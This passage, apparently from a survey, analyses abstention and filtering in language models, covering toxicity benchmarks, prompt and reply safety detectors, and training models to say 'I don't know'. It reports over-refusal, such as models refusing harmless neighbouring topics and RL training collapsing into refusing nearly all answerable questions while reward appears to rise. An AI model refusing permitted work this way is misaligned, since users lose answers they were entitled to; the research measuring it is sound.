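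These tests count every abstention as a wrong answer, so they show that giving up early can save computation on a larger model, but they don't measure how accurate the remaining answers are. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) likewise lets the system answer early or pass a question that seems unsolvable to a fallback, and it counts the tokens used for intermediate checks in the total computation. Counting these tokens matters more for methods that ask the model for trial answers than for the probe of Davidov and colleagues, which uses activations the model has already computed.

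## Tests on toxic text

Abstention can also keep a system from showing toxic text. Selective accuracy then becomes the non-toxic rate, the share of shown continuations that are not toxic. Suppose a model writes 100 continuations and 20 of them are toxic. If the system withholds 30, including 18 of the toxic ones, then 68 of the 70 it shows are non-toxic, a rate of 97 percent.

Models can succeed more easily on toxicity tests than in mathematics, where a sum has one right answer. Almost any bland sentence is non-toxic, even one unrelated to the prompt. A model that ended every harmless opening with "and so on" would have a perfect non-toxic rate without ever abstaining, so evaluators need other tests to measure whether the text is useful.

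### Harmless openings with toxic endings

RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues took from web pages, contains far more toxicity than ordinary text. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Cutting the sentences in half gave them about 22,000 toxic openings and 77,000 non-toxic ones. Half of the full sentences had toxicity scores of about 0.5 or more, so at least about 28,000 of the non-toxic openings must have come from toxic sentences.

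Five models, including GPT-3, each wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every opening. GPT-3 produced toxic text at least once for 87 percent of the toxic openings and 50 percent of the harmless ones. The 50 percent figure counts openings, so the share of continuations that were toxic could be much lower. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, a 2.7 percent chance per continuation would be enough to produce that figure, because 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5. If the risk varies between openings, the average chance per continuation must be higher than 2.7 percent.

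Models continue text in ways that resemble their training data, which includes toxic web pages. For 1,225 of the prompts, all five models wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or higher for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of". Such prompts have both harmless and toxic continuations, and which one appears can depend on the random draw during sampling, which a score computed from the prompt can't predict.

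### The mid-generation rule on 500 prompts

Davidov and colleagues tested their rule on prompts from this collection, drawing 500 at random for training and another 500 for testing. The rule halts generation when a probe's running estimate of success falls below a threshold. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the continuations, and Claude labelled them. The rule reached a non-toxic rate of 1.00 at 30 percent abstention. The baselines used only the prompt. The best one, which asked the model whether it could answer, yes or no, did not reach 1.00 until 60 percent abstention.

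On mathematics, the same yes/no question often did little better than abstaining at random. One likely reason for the difference is that Claude judged each opening together with its continuation, so an offensive prompt can be enough for a toxic label. The wording of a mathematics problem rarely makes it so clear that the model will fail. Safety training may also help, if it makes a model less willing to say yes to an offensive prompt.

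At 30 percent abstention, the system shows 350 of the 500 continuations and withholds 150. If none of the 350 is toxic, at most 150 of the 500 are, so showing everything would have given a non-toxic rate of at least 70 percent. At 60 percent abstention, the yes/no method withholds 300 continuations of the same prompts. If the model wrote the same text for both methods, at least 150 of those 300 were non-toxic.

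The abstention rate at which a method reaches a perfect non-toxic rate depends on very few items. The yes/no method reaches it only when it withholds its highest-scoring toxic continuation, so a few badly ranked sentences could account for the whole gap between 30 and 60 percent. If three of the 350 continuations shown at 30 percent abstention had been toxic, for instance, the method's non-toxic rate would still have been 99.1 percent.

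The true rate of toxic text could still be above zero even though all 350 continuations were clean. If it were 0.85 percent, 350 continuations would all be clean 5 percent of the time, so the 95 percent upper limit is about 0.85 percent. At that rate, a service that showed a million continuations would show more than 8,000 toxic ones. For the yes/no method, which showed only 200 continuations, the limit is about 1.5 percent. Both limits are a little too low, since these two abstention rates stand out only because every continuation shown at them was clean.

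The experiment used only one model, which was trained for mathematics, so its continuations of web sentences may differ from a general chatbot's. Claude provided both the training and test labels. If Claude mislabels a certain kind of sentence, the probe can learn the same mistake, and its wrong predictions will count as correct in the test.

Like the mathematics tests, this experiment had no baseline that scores the finished text. The omission is more serious here because the continuations are about a sentence long and take little computation to finish. A system could even ask Claude the same question about every finished sentence that the experiment used to label toxicity. If Claude answered consistently, this filter would reach a non-toxic rate of 100 percent without withholding anything Claude considers harmless. It would need one extra model call per sentence, whereas the probe adds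 almost no computation.

### Screening the prompt

Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) screen prompts without a separate detector in *Toxicity Detection for Free*. They found that a model's probabilities for the first token of its reply differ between toxic and harmless prompts, even when it goes on to answer both. Tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", are more probable after a toxic prompt. Their method, MULI, converts the probabilities of the possible first tokens into scores and computes a weighted sum of them. The model has to process the prompt anyway, so the extra computation is negligible.

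They tested it with Llama 2 7B on ToxicChat, a set with 4,721 harmless and 362 toxic test prompts. The table shows the share of toxic prompts that each detector caught when it was allowed to block 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the harmless ones:

| Detector | Caught at 1% of harmless prompts blocked | Caught at 0.1% of harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81.2% | 42.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 49.7% | 5.3% |
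| OpenAI's moderation service | 39.0% | 6.1% |

Such strict limits matter because most prompts are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are toxic. At the 1 percent setting, MULI would catch 81 of them and block about 1,000 harmless prompts. At the 0.1 percent setting, it would catch 43 and block about 100.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a November test of a filter called Jev that shows the same conflict on a smaller scale. Filtering inputs cut the share of harmful prompts that got an answer from 73.2 to 2.4 percent. It also raised refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts, which are worded to resemble harmful requests, from 1.2 to 10.8 percent. Ordinary harmless prompts would probably trigger fewer refusals, since few of them resemble harmful requests so closely.

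### Filtering the reply

An output filter checks text after the model has written it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested an early example. The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, and the system showed the first one that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, the system showed the one with the lowest score, so it never abstained. With 25 outputs per prompt, the filter lowered the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text at least once from 44 to 5 percent. For toxic prompts, the share fell from 87 to 31 percent.

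Screening prompts and filtering replies can lead to different decisions because a harmful request may get a harmless reply. *Safe responses matter* (2026), which studies models that also take images as input, gives a refusal and a warning that cites the law as examples. An input filter blocks such a request regardless of what the model would have written. The paper identifies this as the root cause of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

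*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies to show how often the two differ in harmfulness. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful replies came from harmless prompts, but 6,091 of the 18,768 replies to harmful prompts, about a third, were harmless. A screen that blocked every harmful prompt and no others would therefore have stopped almost all the harmful replies, along with those 6,091 harmless ones. These proportions reflect how the researchers built the dataset, partly with a model that lacked the usual safety restrictions, so they will differ in ordinary use.

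These figures differ sharply from those for RealToxicityPrompts, where harmless openings often led to toxic text. That test had older models continue sentences from the web, whereas most of the newer prompts are requests to an assistant. Screening prompts therefore looks more promising for an assistant than for a system that completes sentences.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, tested the same detector, StreamGuard, on both prompts and replies. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the detector flags. Three benchmarks have both kinds of test:

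| Benchmark | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies, judged token by token |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 99.7 | 83.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 84.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 89.5 | 77.8 |

The prompt test measures how well a detector recognises harmful requests, while the reply test measures how well it recognises harmful replies. A detector could recognise every harmful request without predicting which ones the model would fulfil, so the higher scores for prompts do not show that prompt screening is the better safeguard.

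The paper also compares judging replies during generation with judging them afterward, which the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not do. Qwen3Guard, another safety detector, has one version that judges complete replies and one that judges them as they appear. Averaged over six sets of replies, the largest complete-reply version has an F1 of 83.6, the largest streaming version 80.4, and StreamGuard, which also works during generation, 81.9. Waiting for the complete reply gives slightly better decisions.

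### Text the user has already seen

Chatbots often display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that needs the complete reply either delays the display or acts too late. Hu and colleagues describe providers that try to erase a toxic reply after it has appeared, but by then the user may have read it or a program may have received it.

The mid-generation rule has a similar problem, which the non-toxic rate does not measure. If the rule stops a continuation at the fifteenth token, the test counts the whole continuation as withheld, but in a streaming system the user has already seen fourteen tokens. To achieve the measured rate, the system would have to hold back all text until the continuation finishes, as an output filter does.

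Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a detector for streaming that reads an average of 18 percent of a reply's tokens and classifies the reply about as well as a detector that reads all of it. Harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the harmful replies in their data, so a user could still see some of these words before the system stops.

Kavumba and colleagues tested how soon StreamGuard stops unsafe replies, using 813 examples. It stopped 92.6 percent by the end of the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe and 2.5 percent later, but missed the other 4.9 percent. A stop that counts as on time may still come after the user has read most of the unsafe sentence. In a separate test, the detector wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of harmless replies that resembled unsafe ones.

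StreamGuard is meant to stop a reply before it becomes explicit. For each partial reply in its training data, four models wrote four continuations each, and a safety detector scored them. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score, so it can give a high score to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions appear. Kavumba and colleagues object to the simpler method of labeling every partial reply by its final outcome, because it marks even a first word such as "The" as unsafe whenever the full reply turns out unsafe.

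Davidov and colleagues use that simpler method. It relies on the labels averaging out over many similar openings, and 500 training prompts may be too few for that. A weakness of StreamGuard's method is that its targets describe how the four models continue a text, and the model it later monitors may behave differently.

The training targets also determine how cautious the detector is. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard to predict the highest continuation score instead of the average, it missed only 3.8 percent of unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 6.8 percent of harmless ones.

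### Whose harmless text the system withholds

A system can have a non-toxic rate of 100 percent and still treat users very unevenly. Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations, of which 50 are toxic and 950 are harmless, including 100 in African American English. A system withholds all 50 toxic continuations and 50 harmless ones. If it withholds harmless text at the same rate in every dialect, it withholds about five of the 100 in African American English, but if its errors all fall on that dialect, it withholds 50. The non-toxic rate is 100 percent and coverage is 90 percent in both cases.

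Real toxicity detectors make more errors on some groups' language. Welbl and colleagues prompted a model with tweets in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans. By the automatic score, 72 percent of the African American English tweets and 59 percent of the others led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts. Human raters saw almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10, though they rated only 100 continuations per group.

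Detectors also flag reclaimed terms, which are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) let users decide how to handle borderline text in a chatbot's replies. When the filter flagged a reply with a score between 0.35 and 0.7, users could choose to see it and then decide whether to filter similar text in future. They chose to see every such reply, and 68 percent of the time they allowed similar text from then on. The filter intervened 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 under a fixed threshold.

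That was a pilot with usable data from 27 participants, all volunteers from Google DeepMind's internal groups on responsible AI and related topics, so other users might choose differently. Still, the result suggests that a fixed threshold withholds a good deal of text that readers would accept. The chatbot's usability score also rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100.

Making a model refuse one topic can also make it refuse related ones. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, measured this with SELECT, a benchmark of topics arranged from broad to narrow. The topics are harmless so that a model's existing safety training does not affect the result. They made models refuse questions about one topic, such as rivers. A model should then also refuse questions about the Nile, a narrower topic, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies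 of water in general.

| Model and method | Refused the topic | Refused narrower topics | Answered neighbouring and broader topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions with examples | 99.7% | 79.6% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instructions with examples | 99.4% | 97.6% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, changed activations | 97.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 82.2% | 76.3% | 69.6% |

GPT-4o and Gemma refuse questions on the target topic almost equally often, but Gemma also refuses more than three quarters of the related questions it should answer, and GPT-4o answers a fifth of the narrower questions it should refuse. A test with only questions about the target topic, such as rivers, would miss both failures. On combined topics such as "books about people", which were harder, fine-tuned models answered only 47.7 percent of the related questions they should have answered. Vasisht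 and colleagues warn that a model trained to refuse questions about terrorism might start refusing questions about Islam.

### When the judge is wrong

Every non-toxic rate depends on who or what judges the text. Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective API, the toxicity detector behind their dataset, on 88 percent of 100 web documents but only 80 percent of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. Human judgements are also an imperfect standard. Welbl and colleagues measured agreement among their raters at 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

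Judge errors matter more as a system gets safer. Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong filtering, most of the continuations Perspective still scored as very likely toxic were false alarms. Of the continuations from their most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering that score would have removed mostly harmless text, much of it about gay people.

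The threshold of 0.5 is also less natural than it looks. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Perspective's developers normalised its scores on data that was half toxic. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated on such data, a score of 0.5 would mean only a 5 percent chance of toxicity in a collection where 5 percent of the texts are toxic.

Perspective's scores also changed over time, because its developers retrained it, and they didn't announce every update. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 models on another toxicity benchmark. Researchers therefore can't compare non-toxic rates from different years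 unless they rescore all the text with the same version.

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, the original judge for RealToxicityPrompts, will shut it down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking requests for new access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but researchers who test new models on RealToxicityPrompts after the shutdown will need a different judge.

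## Training the model itself to abstain

The selectors in the earlier sections decide from outside the model which of its answers to show, without changing them. Developers can instead train the model to write "I don't know" itself, either with examples to imitate or with rewards for abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong.

### Labels from the model's own mistakes

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to say whether it is sure of its answers. The method has the model answer every training question once and compares its answers with the reference answers. Each training example then contains the question, the reference answer, a follow-up asking whether the model is sure, and either "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the first attempt was right. After fine-tuning, the system asks the same follow-up and treats "unsure" as an abstention. In a variant,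 an expression of uncertainty replaces the reference answer for questions the model got wrong, so that the model learns to decline outright.

The R-Tuning paper describes refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. Models trained this way on five datasets also ranked their answers better on a sixth than ordinary fine-tuned models did. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result. A version of R-Tuning trained on factual questions abstained on 91.3 percent of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K and got 2.4 percent right, although the model had solved 83.0 percent before that training. Learning to refuse may not be the only cause, because fine-tuning on reference answers without any "I don't know" labels also cut accuracy, to 16.3 percent.

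### Rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors

TruthRL, the method that Wei's team proposes, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own replies and earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns r instead of 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so answering pays when

p > (1 + r) / 2

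Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three values of r on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Abstention rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 76% |

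The model responded in the right direction but did not follow the rule closely. In the bottom row, it should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure, but only 76 percent of its answers were right, so it probably still answered many questions on which abstaining would have scored higher.

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several replies to each question. It computes each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Replies with a positive advantage become more likely. If a group contains one abstention (reward 0) and one wrong answer (reward −1), their advantages are +1 and −1, so the model learns to abstain on that question. If the abstention's reward were also −1, both advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair. In a group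 with one abstention and one right answer, the abstention's advantage is −1.

Before training, the Llama model got 48.8 percent of the CRAG questions right and 43.5 percent wrong. TruthRL with r set to 0 raised right answers to 56.6 percent and cut wrong answers to 19.4 percent. Training that treated abstentions as errors raised accuracy further, to 60.3 percent, but the model almost stopped abstaining and got 39.5 percent wrong. When the questions came without documents, TruthRL cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61.4 to 12.9 percent, averaged over four datasets, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7 to 18.6 percent.

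### Better answers or better abstention

TruthRL changes both what the model answers and when it abstains, so these results don't show how much each change contributes. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects in a 2026 comparison. They trained three models on three factual datasets with TruthRL, R-Tuning and a third method, UCPO, then compared each trained model with outside selectors at matched coverage.

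Suppose the starting model answers all N questions and gets E wrong. An abstention method can remove errors by changing answers, which corrects some and breaks others, or by withholding answers that would have been wrong:

errors left = E − (corrected − broken) − wrong answers withheld

If the system answers a share c of the questions, dividing by cN gives its selective risk:

risk = r₀ / c − G_ans − (1 − c) / c × G_dis

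Here r₀ is E / N, the starting error rate. G_ans, the answering ability, is the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. Two methods that start from the same model and have the same coverage share r₀ and c, so any difference in risk must come from G_ans and G_dis.

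For example, suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. An outside selector withholds 40 answers, 34 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors among 60 answers and a risk of 26.7 percent. A trained model also abstains on 40 questions, 34 of which it used to get wrong, so both have a G_dis of 85 percent. But among the 60 questions it still answers, training has corrected five wrong answers and made two correct ones wrong. Its G_ans is therefore 3/60, or 5 percent, and its risk is 13/60, or 21.7 percent.

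The real results are much like this example. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, TruthRL with r at 0 had a risk of 26.9 percent, compared with 31.3 percent for the starting model with semantic entropy as the selector. TruthRL was no better at spotting errors, since the starting model had been wrong on 84.29 percent of the questions TruthRL withheld and 84.64 percent of those the selector withheld. Its lower risk came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.07 percent, whereas a selector cannot change answers.

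The split classifies each abstention by whether the starting model's answer was right, so it would count an abstention as a success even if the model had learned the right answer during training and abstained anyway. Forcing the trained model to answer would show how often this happens.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If better answers explain the lead, ordinary training for accuracy should provide the same benefit. Zhang's team tested this by adding outside selectors to the accuracy-trained versions of their models, a method they call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). The table gives average selective risk in percent, with all systems in a row at the coverage of the abstention-trained model:

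| Abstention-trained model | Average coverage | Its own risk | Starting model with semantic entropy | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0 | 24.6 | 25.5 | 22.6 |
| TruthRL, r = −0.5 | 55% | 27.3 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 25.9 |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 56% | 26.9 | 31.3 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, r = 0.5 | 55% | 28.1 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

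R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a selector applied to a model with no extra training. TruthRL was much stronger than either. TAPS with a probe had 1.5 percentage points lower risk than TruthRL on average and won 17 of 27 comparisons, but with semantic entropy its lead was only 0.2 points.

The average lead of TAPS with a probe over TruthRL also comes entirely from one model. On Qwen3-8B, which writes a long reasoning trace before answering, TAPS with a probe had 5.05 points lower risk than TruthRL. On the other two models, TruthRL had lower risk by 0.30 points on average. One model is too few to conclude that outside selection works better for reasoning models. All three models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and the questions need only short answers.

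The clearer advantage of TAPS is that moving its threshold can set coverage to any level. Adding a probe to a TruthRL model also gives some control over coverage, and on two datasets this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage. But the probe can only lower coverage, because the model wrote no answers to the questions it declined.

### Why the answer rate barely moves

In theory, developers could control a trained model's coverage by changing r, the reward for abstaining. In these experiments, raising r from −0.5 to 0 and then 0.5 raised the break-even confidence from 25 to 75 percent, but average coverage barely changed, at 55.4, 55.8 and 55.4 percent. Coverage moved by more than five points only for Llama on PopQA, where the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher.

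Qwen2.5-7B showed the same problem over a wider range of rewards. With r at −1, where an abstention earns the same as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its coverage dropped abruptly, even though answering still has the higher expected reward at any confidence above 5 percent. Raising r further had little effect.

The way GRPO scales rewards could explain much of this. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 whether abstaining earns −0.9 or 0.5. The advantages are zero only if abstaining earns exactly −1, the same as a wrong answer. The same holds for any group with just two kinds of outcome, so r matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. But the abstention rates in Wei's team's experiments on CRAG did rise with r, from 15 to 34 percent, and the difference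 between the two sets of experiments remains unexplained.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, describe a more extreme failure, in which the model ends up answering almost nothing. Suppose a model answers half of its questions with 90 percent accuracy and the other half with 20 percent. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, so the break-even confidence is 82 percent. Answering everything loses 1.475 points per question on average, abstaining on everything earns 0, and answering only the easy half earns 0.225. A rational system would answer only the easy half, but training can produce a model that abstains on everything.

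The reason lies in how training changes the probability of answering, p. Write p as σ(v), where v is a number the model computes and σ squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. The effect of the reward on v is proportional to

p(1 − p) × average reward for answering

At first, errors on hard questions dominate. Because easy and hard questions share much of the model's machinery, training pushes down the probability of answering both. Developers usually add a penalty, the KL term, that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. But its pull on v is proportional to

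p(1 − p) × (v − v₀)

where v₀ is the original value. As p approaches zero, both forces fade together. At p = 0.5 the shared factor is 0.25, and at p = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so the model gets stuck. Meanwhile its average reward rises from −1.475 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

Che and colleagues reproduced the failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which chose whether to answer or refuse at the first token. On 500 questions it could answer, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse in all three runs. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed in a single run, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

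This theory does not fully explain the narrow range in the TruthRL experiments. Qwen2.5-7B initially answered only about 20 percent of PopQA questions correctly, so it lost points by answering everything, yet after training with r at 0 it still answered 20 percent of the questions. TruthRL models write "I don't know" as their final answer after reasoning, but Che's team did not test refusals in free text.

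### Two repairs

*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still trains the model to abstain but replaces the fixed reward for abstaining. In the paper's tests with a fixed reward, right answers earned 1, wrong answers 0 and abstentions a set amount in between. During training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B almost never abstained, while Llama 3.1 8B abstained nearly 100 percent of the time when the abstention reward was 0.5 or more.

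Zeng and colleagues attribute the low abstention to a bias in which an abstention gets a negative advantage whenever right answers are common enough in its group. But under their formula, the advantage is negative exactly when the share of answers that are right exceeds the abstention reward. That is the break-even rule for that question, so the sign is correct. Any fault must lie in the size of the adjustments or in how they carry over to other questions.

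UCPO calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers by comparing them only with each other. An abstention's advantage is the right answers' advantage multiplied by a factor that depends on the mix of outcomes. Under the basic formula, an abstention has an advantage of 1.8 in a group of eight responses with one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention. If six answers are right and one is wrong, its advantage is 0.13. After this training, Llama abstained on 39 percent of mathematics problems, and its selective accuracy was 28.5 percent, compared with 19.1 percent when it answered everything.

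UCPO therefore avoided the extremes, but in Zhang's comparison its models were not good at choosing which questions to answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15 percent of the Natural Questions, where its starting accuracy was about 33 percent. Yet it answered 37 percent of the harder PopQA questions and got 61 percent of those answers wrong.

Che's team leave abstention out of training. Their model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the system applies a confidence threshold only in use, to decide when to abstain. The reward has two parts, one for correctness and one for accurate confidence, which is 1 minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The second part alone can favor a less accurate model. A model that is right 40 percent of the time and reports 40 percent confidence gets 0.76 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets 1. Giving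 correctness a weight above 1 ensures that the reward no longer favors lower accuracy.

With a weight of 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47 to about 80 percent and its accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. The confidence score came from a small classifier on the prompt's activations, so the test does not show that the repair works for confidence stated in words. The resulting system is also more like TAPS than TruthRL, because it too uses a threshold outside the model to decide whether to abstain.

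### What a trained model can do without a selector

Even so, training has practical advantages. A TruthRL model abstains without a separate component that has to be run and refitted. Someone who downloads the model, or sees only its text output, still gets the abstentions.

A model that abstains in words can also withhold only part of an answer, while a selector has to show or hide the whole answer. Zhang's grading instructions include a reply about Barack Obama's children that names Malia and says it doesn't know the other child's name. The grader counts this reply as an abstention, even though it gives the user one of the names.

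Training a model to abstain on one task does not always make it abstain too often on others. After TruthRL training on CRAG, a model abstained on only 2.7 percent of GSM8K problems and solved 84.6 percent, slightly more than the model without this training.

### Whether the decision follows the model's confidence

A model could learn to say "I don't know" in response to certain topics or phrasings without estimating its own accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues tested this on 1,000 factual questions by giving GPT-4o the option to abstain without telling it how confident it had to be to answer. The model's confidence, measured beforehand from its answer probabilities, predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. The model acted as if it needed to be about 77 percent confident to answer.

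But GPT-4o used that confidence inefficiently. It abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, yet its accuracy rose only from 63.7 percent on all questions to 69.1 percent on those it answered. If the option to abstain didn't otherwise change its answers, about 60 percent of those it withheld were right. Its answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so under the bell-curve assumption from earlier sections, a selector using them would reach about 94 percent accuracy at the same coverage. The prompt may have made matters worse by falsely warning that some questions had no correct option.

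To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran's team averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations separately over 25 confident and 25 unconfident trials, then added or subtracted the difference while the model processed new questions. The model abstained 66.5 percent of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 percent under the strongest push towards high confidence. The team attributes 67 percent of the effect to changes in confidence and 26 percent to changes in how the model turns confidence into a decision.

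The first figure probably overstates the role of confidence in the answer, because the measure includes the probability of the "abstain" option, which almost determines the choice. The experiment does show that the altered activations control abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the model first estimates its accuracy and then acts on the estimate.

Telling a model what confidence threshold to use changes its behaviour, but the model doesn't apply the threshold precisely. When GPT-4o was 80 percent confident and the instructed threshold was only 46 percent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it.

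Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used answerable and unanswerable questions to look for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. Just before the model writes, they subtract the score of its most likely abstaining token from that of its most likely answering token. Across ten models, the sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27 percent of them.

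The researchers traced the margin to a small set of components, typically about 5 percent of the model's total. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Multiplying the output of the answering components by ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions when the output of the abstaining components was multiplied by as much as 1,000.

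A small classifier trained on these components decided correctly 81.4 percent of the time, 12.2 points more often than the models' own margins. A classifier trained on an equal number of other components gained almost nothing. An existing detector that uses the full activations reached 79 percent. The models therefore contained information about answerability that their decisions did not fully use. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, the errors that TruthRL and R-Tuning mainly try to prevent.

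## Questions that have no correct answer

If the clip question left out how many clips Natalia sold in April, the model should decline to answer or ask for the number. Selective accuracy does not count either response as correct, because it excludes all declined questions, whether or not they had an answer.

Suppose a test has six ordinary questions and four with a number missing, and its makers have labelled each one as answerable or unanswerable. Two systems each answer six of the ten:

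| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right, wrong, declined | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 2 |
| Unanswerable: answered, declined | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Coverage | 60% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy | 67% | 67% |
| Abstention recall | 75% | 50% |
| Abstention precision | 75% | 50% |

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the system declines. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Both systems have the same selective accuracy, but A is better at recognising which questions have no answer. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It can mislead, because a system that declined all ten questions would have a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 40 percent and an F1 of 57 percent, higher than B's 50.

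This precision is stricter than the one in earlier sections, which counted an abstention as correct if the model's answer would have been wrong. If system A would have failed the answerable question it declined, its precision would be 100 percent by the earlier definition. The labels here record only whether a question is answerable, so abstaining on an answerable question lowers a model's precision even if it would have answered incorrectly.

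### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, with about 35,000 prompts in total. Some questions have answers that nobody knows, that have changed since the model's training, or that depend on opinion. Others rest on a false premise, leave out necessary facts, or don't make clear what the user wants. The researchers made unanswerable versions of problems from GSM8K and two other datasets by deleting everything before the final question. The clip problem would then contain only the question of how many clips Natalia sold in April and May together.

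They tested 20 models and had a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, judge whether each reply was an abstention. Precision was close to 100 percent for most models on most datasets, so they concentrated on recall. These are averages across the datasets:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
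| The same, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same, trained to reason (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Making Llama 3.1 fifty times larger raised recall by only two points. Reasoning training lowered recall by 20 points in one model and 28 in the other, while accuracy rose by three and five points. The paper gives the average drop in recall as 24 percent, but that figure is in percentage points. The two models lost 30 and 39 percent of their original recall.

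Recall also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. One problem requires finding how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall, but gives neither the ladder's length nor any other speed. In its reasoning trace, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing and tried several possible lengths, then answered 6√2 metres per second.

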